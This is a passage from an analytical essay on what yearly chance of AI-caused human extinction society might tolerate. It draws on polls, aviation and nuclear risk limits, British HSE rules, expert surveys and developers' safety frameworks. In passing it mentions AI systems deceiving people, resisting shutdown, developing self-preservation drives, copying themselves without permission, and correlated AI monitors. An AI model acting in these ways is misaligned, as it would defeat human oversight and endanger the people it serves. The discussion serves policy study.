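None of these problems is unique to polls. Jones's break-even risk also depended heavily on an assumption that an economist had to pick. If the people at risk should have the final say, as HSE held, a method that consults them has some merit, even if it does so clumsily. A poll can also include people who never use AI, whom a study of users would miss.

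Public opinion on AI is fairly steady. The share of Americans who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, despite dramatic news in between. Opinion in Australia changed more, but over two years. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. These figures would vary much more if people were answering at random.

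Preferences between policies also hold under some changes to the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards won every pairing that included them. The institute favours regulation and designed the choices, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but an opponent of regulation could run the same test with different pairs.

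A common objection to such polls is that the public knows too little about AI, and the evidence on whether knowing more makes people more cautious is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's survey included a quiz on what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This suggests that better information would make the public more cautious. However, some of the quiz questions were about whether AI can deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had followed the debate about AI's dangers would have known the answers, so the quiz partly measured familiarity with the worries it seemed to explain. Among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with only 39% of adults with low quiz scores.

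In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans wanted 57% of the focus in policy debates to be on science and 42% on the public's values, which suggests that the public doesn't want its values to decide everything. This division makes sense if scientists estimate the risk and the public helps decide how much of it to bear.

### How polls fare on the five tests

Unlike most sources, a national poll includes adults of every income and opinion. But Australians make up about 0.3% of the people whom human extinction would kill, and no pollster can question children too young to answer or people not yet born. Nothing technical prevents pollsters from asking SARA's questions in India or Nigeria, where people may have more to gain from AI and different views about what to risk for it.

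Polls could do very well on relevance, because a pollster can name the exact harm. SARA came close with its questions about catastrophes, and a follow-up could cover extinction within a fixed time span. But respondents usually have less than a minute per question, so they have little chance to learn what experts disagree about or to test their first reaction against someone else's. Rejecting the risk in a poll also doesn't let them avoid it, because developers carry on whatever the answer is.

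Most respondents have no financial stake in AI companies, so they are fairly independent, but the people who write the questions may not be. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want stricter rules, and a developer could commission a poll that asked only about cures for cancer. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Publishing the full questionnaire helps readers spot a one-sided choice of questions, and having opponents agree on the wording beforehand would help more.

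### From survey answers to a yearly limit

SARA is the only one of these surveys that can offer an answer to the test question. What the answer is depends on which of its results we use and how we read it:

| SARA result | How to read it | Tolerable yearly chance of extinction, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% want at least airline safety | As many expected deaths a year as in aviation | 0.0002 |
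| 94% want at least airline safety | As risky for each person as ten flights a year | 0.003 |
| Half refuse a 1% risk | 1% by 2100 | 1.4 |
| Half refuse a 1% risk | 1% over ten years | 10 |

The highest figure is about 55,000 times the lowest, and all four come from the same 933 people. The result about a 1% risk deserves more weight, because respondents knew both the probability and the benefit. If half refuse a 1% risk, the median respondent's limit is about 1%, or 1.4 in 10,000 a year when spread over the years to 2100. The limit should be no higher for extinction, the worst catastrophe the question could have covered. It should be lower if AI does less than solve climate change and add 20 years to people's lives.

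## Thresholds borrowed from other industries

Nearly all the Australians in the SARA survey wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying. Aviation regulators set written safety limits long ago, and regulators of nuclear power and chemical plants have their own. A government without an accident record for AI could adopt one of these limits and make it stricter, because an AI disaster could cause extinction, which is worse than a plane crash.

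To justify borrowing a risk limit from another industry, a government would have to show that the limit was a sound choice for that industry. It would also have to show that AI resembles that industry in the ways that made the limit suitable: similar benefits, similar exposure, familiar kinds of failure, and some means of checking whether companies comply. Finally, it would need a rule for how much stricter the limit should become as the possible death toll rises.

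### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known figure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under its 1988 guidance, which Koessler and colleagues quote, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Aviation regulators based their limit on catastrophic system failures on accident statistics. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them began with a fault in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators therefore decided that new designs should have no more than one such accident in ten million flight-hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them, so that each could occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

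One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single type of failure. The limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is about one in ten million per flight-hour, and that excludes pilot error and bad weather. A government that used one in a billion as the limit for a whole AI system would be copying a figure meant for one part of a machine. The starting point for these limits was the level of safety airlines had already achieved. People kept flying at that level, which shows they accepted the risk, but nobody had asked them whether it was acceptable.

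Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of deaths to economic benefit from aviation, which allows a type of ship to cause more deaths if it contributes more to the economy. Airline accidents kill about 150 people a year. By the same method, an AI industry worth as much as the airlines could cause 150 expected deaths a year, and one worth ten times as much could cause 1,500. If all of these expected deaths came from the risk of human extinction, the tolerable chance of extinction would be about 1 in 55 million a year in the first case and 1 in 5.5 million in the second. This method takes benefits into account, but it treats twice the economic value as a reason to allow twice the deaths.

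### The American nuclear goals

Limits are often set only after something has gone wrong. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare risk management in four industries and give American dams as an example. Congress passed safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

Nuclear power followed a similar course after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members the president appoints, then drew up safety goals. It consulted the public, published a trial version in 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986. One of them is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Americans at the time had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so a reactor could add about 1 in 2 million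 a year. The 1 in 2,000 came from accident statistics, but the commissioners had to judge that a further 0.1% was too little to matter.

Deaths among people living near a nuclear plant are hard to calculate, so engineers mostly work with limits on what happens inside the plant. Behrens and Özcan report that the American limit is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. France limits reactor failure to 1 in 100,000. A government that wanted to copy "the nuclear limit" would therefore have to choose between national limits that differ tenfold for much the same technology.

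These limits also apply to each reactor separately. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the American limit for core damage, a meltdown would happen somewhere about every 23 years.

### Sizewell B and the British limits

Britain's limits came out of a planning dispute. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, and the government held a public inquiry under the barrister Sir Frank Layfield. The inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to the catalogue entry for Layfield (1987), in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*.

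Layfield found that the public had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. There was some confusion among the experts too. According to ONR, Britain's current nuclear regulator, Layfield noted that the inspectors' safety principles, first published in 1979, differed from the Board's design criteria. HSE quotes him as saying that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

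HSE published the document in February 1988. A minister told the House of Lords that it was "a contribution to public discussion", according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. HSE took comments until May, and these were made public the following January (Hansard, 1989). A revised edition followed in 1992.

HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It set the upper limit by taking 1 in 1,000, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and making it ten times stricter for people who had not chosen the danger. The result was close to the average person's risk of dying on the road. So HSE also derived its upper limit from existing risks, and the British limits rest partly on the kind of inference Starr made.

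Risks between the two levels are tolerable only if the company has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical plants and other major hazard sites, requires companies to show this case by case. A company can decline a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

This condition would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer estimates that its systems have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction each year. That is below the upper limit, but a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 200,000 expected deaths a year. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*), so the safeguard would be worth £200 billion a year. ALARP would therefore make almost any effective safeguard compulsory. A government that copied the 1 in 10,000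 limit without ALARP would have a much laxer rule than Britain's.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

Limits on individual risk do not reflect how many people die together. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it this year. Small accidents might kill one of them a year on average, or there might be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills them all. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but most people would regard the explosion as a different kind of problem. For such cases, regulators also consider societal risk, which HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

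They measure it with an FN curve, where N is a number of deaths and F is how often accidents kill at least that many people. Here is an invented plant with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Happens once in | An accident at least this deadly happens once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 100 years | 91 years |
| Fire | 10 | 1,000 years | 990 years |
| Explosion | 100 | 100,000 years | 100,000 years |

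Analysts plot the last column as a curve, with deaths along the bottom and frequency up the side, usually on scales where each step is a factor of ten. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve has to stay below it everywhere.

HSE's main limit is a single point on that chart. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented plant is well within this limit, but HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, note that HSE defines its limits for individual risk clearly but gives only guidance on societal risk.

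To get from that point to a limit for 500 or 5,000 deaths, someone has to choose the slope of the line. If tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths is the same for accidents of every size. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer. Dutch planners have used the square rule for chemical plants.

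Supporters of the square rule think 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, because a disaster can also destroy a town and the institutions that would help it recover. Opponents reply that each victim loses as much either way, and that money spent preventing rare disasters could save more people from common accidents. Accident statistics can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

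### Extending the curve to extinction

If we extend HSE's point to any number of deaths, the tolerable yearly frequency is

F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a

where a is 1 for the proportional rule and 2 for the square rule. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, or 160 million times as many as the accident in HSE's limit. With the proportional rule, the tolerable chance is about 1 in 800 billion a year, or roughly one in a trillion. With the square rule it is about 1 in 10^20, a one followed by twenty zeros.

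The choice of rule therefore changes the tolerable risk by a factor of 160 million, so people who agree on which industry AI resembles can still disagree by that much. The choice of industry matters far less. Replacing the American limit for reactor damage with the French one changes the tolerable risk by a factor of ten, and using an industry with a limit 1,000 times stricter than HSE's would change it by a factor of 1,000.

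Risk limits set for chemical plants may also be no guide at all to extinction risk. Regulators set them for accidents that kill dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people and leave everyone else alive to rebuild. One way to avoid extrapolating to larger death tolls is to follow Hong Kong's planning rules, which set a single limit of one in a billion per year for any accident that could kill more than 1,000 people. Applied to extinction, that limit is about 800 times laxer than the proportional rule.

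There is a practical argument for not reducing AI risk indefinitely. If asteroids and other natural disasters already have a 1 in 100 million chance of ending humanity each year, then cutting the risk from AI from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10^20 might cost a great deal and would make almost no difference to anyone's chance of survival.

### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, says that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

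His ratio implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year, or about 7% by 2100. That is in line with the 10% he attributes to some AI company chiefs, if the 10% is spread over the rest of the century. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, however, he told a conference in Munich that the gap was a factor of ten million. That figure comes from dividing a 10% chance of extinction by a limit of 1 in 100 million, but the limit is yearly and the 10% is presumably a total. Converting the 10% to a yearly risk still leaves a gap of about 140,000.

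Russell's figure for the meltdown risk we accept also varies. In Munich, he said it was one in a million a year. Both of his figures are stricter than the American limit of 1 in 10,000 for core damage. If we start from that limit and, as he does, make the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, we get 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year.

Russell does not derive the factor of 10 to 100, and it is lenient by the standards of an FN curve. Suppose a meltdown eventually kills 4,000 people. Extinction would kill two million times as many, so under the proportional rule the limit would fall from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 trillion. Russell's limits allow between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year from extinction, but only 0.0004 from a meltdown. That doesn't make his conclusion wrong. He argues that extinction must be rarer than a meltdown, which hardly anyone would dispute, and most current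 estimates of the risk from AI exceed even the laxest limit in his range. His argument is a good reason to think the estimated risk is too high by nuclear standards, but a much weaker reason to choose any particular limit.

In January 2026 Russell suggested an even stricter limit. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that effective regulation has to bring a risk down to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be zero. The interviewer objected that countries build weapons without demanding zero risk. Russell agreed, though he thought people often exaggerate the danger of extinction from other sources. Taken literally, a limit of zero would rule out any AI with even a remote chance of causing extinction, and no engineer can prove that the chance is exactly zero.

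### The answers side by side

Limits on individual risk apply directly to extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour first has to be multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about 1 in 114,000 a year.

| What the government borrows | Tolerable yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Aviation's limit for all aircraft systems, applied to every hour | 1 in 1,100 |
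| British upper limit for individual risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aviation's limit for one type of failure, applied to every hour | 1 in 114,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| American nuclear goal for accidental death | 1 in 2 million |
| Aviation's ratio of deaths to benefit, if AI is worth as much as airlines | 1 in 55 million |
| Russell's range | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
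| British societal limit, proportional rule | 1 in 800 billion |
| British societal limit, square rule | 1 in 10^20 |

The limit in the top row comes from one of the safest industries in the world, yet it adds up to about a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. It is badly misleading outside its original setting because a passenger is exposed only for the few hours of a flight, while exposure to dangerous AI would never stop. Counting the hours that AI systems run would be no better. A million copies of a model running all year would add up to 8.8 billion hours, and at one catastrophe per billion hours that would mean almost nine catastrophes a year.

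The two British rows come from the same regulator, HSE. One in 10,000 is its limit for individual risk, and one in 800 billion is based on its limit for societal risk. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year amounts to 800,000 expected deaths annually, while the societal limit allows one expected death per century. The individual limit was only meant to ensure that no single neighbour bears too much of the danger, so it is a poor guide to a disaster that would kill everyone.

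### Is AI enough like a reactor or an aeroplane?

The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute put this question to experts at a workshop during the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. People from nuclear power and aviation took part, along with AI developers, safety organisations and EU officials. The OECD's account, under the heading "Beware the analogy", reports participants' objection that frontier AI is new and changes constantly, so there is little data on past incidents. Participants also objected that it is general-purpose, which makes its risks hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI may fail in unprecedented ways and that its effects depend on complicated interactions between technology and society.

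Some participants disputed the point about novelty, because nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The history largely supports them, since regulators were willing to set a limit for a disaster they had not seen. When the NRC published its trial goals in 1983, no commercial reactor had had an accident that killed large numbers of people. Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, a few months before the NRC published its final goals.

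But they did have a way to estimate how likely it was. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and combine them into an estimate for the whole plant. If a reactor has three backup pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three should fail together once in a million attempts. At Fukushima, the failures were not independent, because one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a language model, and three AI monitors built from the same model could all miss the same thing. Even for chemical plants, full FN curves take so much work that HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* looked for a quicker method.

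These objections mostly concern estimates of the risk from AI, and a society can decide what it will tolerate before anyone can measure whether a company complies. It might reasonably forbid developers to go ahead unless they can show that the risk is below the limit, which is roughly Russell's view. But poor estimates also affect tolerance itself, because people can hardly be confident, as HSE requires, that someone is properly controlling a risk that nobody can measure.

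AI's generality is a more serious problem for borrowed limits. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unintentionally. AI has countless uses and can do harm in as many ways, so he proposed "behavioural red lines", such as a ban on systems copying themselves without permission. These are closer to capability thresholds than to a tolerance for risk.

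The workshop's participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger. Cybercrime is well established, for example, but AI systems acting on their own are a newer concern. A borrowed limit makes more sense for harms that already occur in other industries than for extinction, which has no precedent in any industry. If an AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, HSE's limit for an explosion should apply just as it would if a person or an ordinary computer controlled them, because the explosion would do the same harm to the neighbours.

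Differences in benefits and exposure affect the tolerance directly. In Munich, Russell gave clear benefits as one reason people accept the risk of a meltdown. AI could bring far greater benefits than one more reactor, so people might accept a higher risk for them. Exposure, however, is a reason for a lower tolerance. Few people live close to more than one nuclear plant, so a limit for each plant protects them fairly well, whereas everyone on Earth would be exposed to risk from every frontier developer at once.

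HSE's rule for new hazards gives some support to borrowing limits from other industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE compares a new hazard with similar existing ones, if there are any, and then requires strict controls. It demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, and considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risks. Under this approach, the limit for an established industry would be the maximum for AI, and it would be reduced substantially to account for what nobody yet understands, but HSE's rule does not specify by how much.

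### Borrowing the procedure

A government can avoid many of these problems by copying how other industries set their limits rather than the limits themselves. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, a public agency decides what risk is acceptable, companies have to prove that they meet the standard, and inspectors check them repeatedly. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set and enforce their own limits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds for AI.

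The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* states that Parliament defines the public's attitude to risk for major hazards in Britain's process industries, taking advice from experts and consulting those who may benefit or be harmed.

Britain's system for limiting workplace exposure to dangerous substances shows how such a procedure can separate estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to tolerate. As HSE described the system in 2001, one committee assessed the science. If it found a level of exposure with minimal risk to health, that level could become the standard. If it could find no safe level, as with some carcinogens, the decision passed to another committee, which weighed the danger against the cost and effort of reducing it. Employers and workers had representatives on the committees, and the public could comment before the limit took effect. A similar arrangement for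 AI could let forecasters argue about the chance of a catastrophe without also deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

Consultation can also lead to a stricter rule than statistics alone would. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities. The consultation paper acknowledged that few people had died in such activities and that licensing was normally for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public still wanted licensing, and it came into force in 1996. HSE attributed this to the high standard of care that society expects from people who look after the young. A limit copied from another sport would not have reflected that expectation.

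Russell has also moved towards this position, urging governments to examine the risks of AI and set an acceptable level for each kind of consequence (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Others want to borrow nuclear engineering practice. A former safety lead at OpenAI called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before developers release frontier models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

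The procedure is slow compared with AI development. Nine years passed between the opening of the Sizewell inquiry and the revised edition of HSE's document, while AI developers release new models every few months. A government could publish a provisional limit and revise it later, much as the NRC did with its trial goals. The procedure also doesn't produce a number by itself. HSE based the one it presented to the public on figures for road deaths and dangerous jobs. For AI, a regulator might present several figures from the table above, explain which rule produced each, and ask people which they could tolerate.

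### Whose limit is it?

Existing limits have a better claim to legitimacy in their own industries than a figure from an economist's model, because accountable public bodies adopted them and often consulted the people affected. Britain's nuclear limits do fairly well on inclusion, information and real choice, because the consultation gave citizens a written explanation of the risk and a chance to object, and Parliament could have rejected nuclear power altogether. However, people across the Channel had no vote on a reactor that could have contaminated their farms.

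Little of this carries over to AI. The people who commented in 1988 were weighing radiation from a power station against the electricity it supplied. They had no information about AI and no opportunity to refuse it, and most of the world's population never took part. The AI experts in the GovAI survey seemed to recognise that relevance is the main weakness.

The regulators who set the old limits were independent of AI companies, which did not exist at the time, but the people who now choose among those limits may not be. A developer could pick Britain's 1 in 10,000 and call it the nuclear industry's standard, while an opponent of AI could apply the square rule to a limit from the same regulator and demand 1 in 10^20. Both could cite a respected public body without having consulted the public.

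## What experts and developers say and do

A regulator that borrowed a risk limit from aviation or nuclear power would still have to find out whether AI exceeds it. It could ask AI experts, many of whom have published estimates of the risk. Some people also treat an expert's estimate as a guide to how much risk society should tolerate. Others conclude that the people who know the technology best must find the danger acceptable, because AI developers warn of catastrophe and keep building.

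### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them, among other things, how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

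*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years. Assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought pragmatic, affordable precautions would cut both figures to about 12%.

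Another survey seems to point the other way. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named a threat to human existence, while more named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly backed the colleague who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The article lists similar estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and has put the figure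 at 10% to 20%, and from Amodei, who has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Here are some of these estimates as yearly chances, along with two from the 2022 forecasting contest behind Noetel's figures:

| Who made the estimate | What might happen | Chance | Yearly chance, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.5 |
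| AI experts in the same contest, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 4 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or severe loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 5 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | over 10% | over 105 |
| Delphi experts, 2025 (mean) | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years | 21.5% | 473 |

### Why the figures differ

The highest figure is almost a thousand times the lowest, but much of the gap arises because people were estimating different things. The Delphi experts counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something like democracy. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. In the forecasting contest, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters put the chance of that by 2030 at no more than 0.35%.

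The London survey measured researchers' concerns, which can differ from their estimates of probability. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam also counted related answers separately, such as the control of AI (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3% gives a total of at most about 10% of researchers.

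Estimates of AI risk vary with the wording of the question, even when the outcome is the same. Grace and colleagues asked different groups slightly different questions. One group gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or severe loss of power in any way, while another gave 10% for this happening because people could not control AI. The second figure should be lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

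Experts also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two outlooks. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources or their own survival, as a means to those goals. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

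### From an estimate to a tolerance

To get a tolerance out of these estimates, one would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Experts know how large the risk is.
2. Experts who found that risk unacceptable would object or stop working on AI.
3. Most of them do neither.
4. So the risk is acceptable to them, and society should defer to their judgement.

The spread of estimates counts against the first premise. The second and third don't account for the many experts who object. Hubinger gave his 10% in support of a warning, so it would be a mistake to infer that he finds 10% acceptable. He may stay at Anthropic because he thinks his work makes extinction less likely, while the colleague he backed decided to leave. Neither decision shows the highest risk that either of them would accept.

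Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance when they asked what pace of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. On another question, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 23% of researchers gave such an outcome that much chance and still didn't choose a slower pace. Fear of falling behind rivals can't explain this, because Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. But these researchers may have doubted that a slower pace would make AI safer. 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

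Even if experts stated a risk tolerance, society would have little reason to adopt it. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging how good or bad each effect would be overall. Better information might close the gap in perceived risk, but how much weight to give a risk is a matter of values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

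Saeri and colleagues also judge whether the risk they estimate is acceptable, saying that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2.1% a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people, so they are clearly right about a catastrophe that kills a million. Their claim is less well supported if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, because HSE's limit concerns deaths. In either case, the standard comes from other industries, and nobody asked the 272 experts what chance they would accept.

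### The superintelligence statement

Many experts have publicly set out conditions for taking the largest risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. It says the ban should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, as well as politicians and celebrities.

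The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge the danger and the public to decide whether to go ahead, but neither sets a numerical limit on risk. A scientist who considers a 1% chance of losing control safe enough could sign, and so could one who insists on 1 in a billion. Scientists are also a long way from consensus. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. If scientists never agree, the ban would become permanent, which amounts to a risk tolerance of zero.

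### Naming a risk and building anyway

Developers say that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building it when they could stop. Their conduct might show how much risk they themselves tolerate. It does not show that a society that lets them continue accepts the risk too, because most of the people at risk have had no realistic chance to stop them.

Developers usually reply that others would build the technology anyway. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

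If developers believe this, we can't infer their tolerance from their conduct. Suppose a careful developer thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if it stays in the race and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. It should stay even if it finds no risk above one in a million acceptable. Now suppose it thinks leaving would lower the chance from 10% to 9.5%. By staying, it shows it is willing to add half a percentage point in return for whatever it hopes to gain. Staying doesn't show, in either case, that it finds a 10% risk acceptable.

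A developer's claim that it adds little risk is most credible when the other developers already make a catastrophe almost certain. In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant reasons that each frontier developer should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk, because there are only three to ten of them. Another objects with an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2%, and it is still 96% after one of them quits, so that developer could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points. With a 1% chance each, the total is about 3%, and one departure removes a third of it.

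The argument that "others would build it anyway" also becomes circular when every company uses it. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Each might be right that quitting alone would achieve little, even though all would be safer if they stopped together. The argument is therefore a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a limit that binds everyone. A developer that makes it sincerely should support such a limit and be able to say at what level of risk everyone should stop. Amodei's call in September for American companies to slow down together is consistent with supporting a shared limit, but no leading developer has specified that level of risk.

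Companies also have financial reasons to continue. Axios notes that Hubinger spoke out weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to Model Republic, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that developers would drop their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs expect a profit. A company that sincerely feared its rivals could behave exactly like one that only wanted the money.

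### What the safety frameworks contain

Developers could end the guesswork about how much risk they tolerate by writing it down. Since 2024 many have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

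None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity, though several define the severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company says how probable such an event must be before the company has to stop. SaferAI's reviewers also found that no company explains how it chose its tolerance, and they gave almost all of them a zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it.

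The frameworks are vaguest about loss of control, the risk closest to the test question. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and explicitly attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them. In a comparison of company policies, the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI does set a numerical threshold for loss of control, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. The figure is precise and easy to check, but nobody knows what chance of catastrophe it corresponds to.

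Most developers rely on capability thresholds and admit that these are hard to set. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons-related capabilities.

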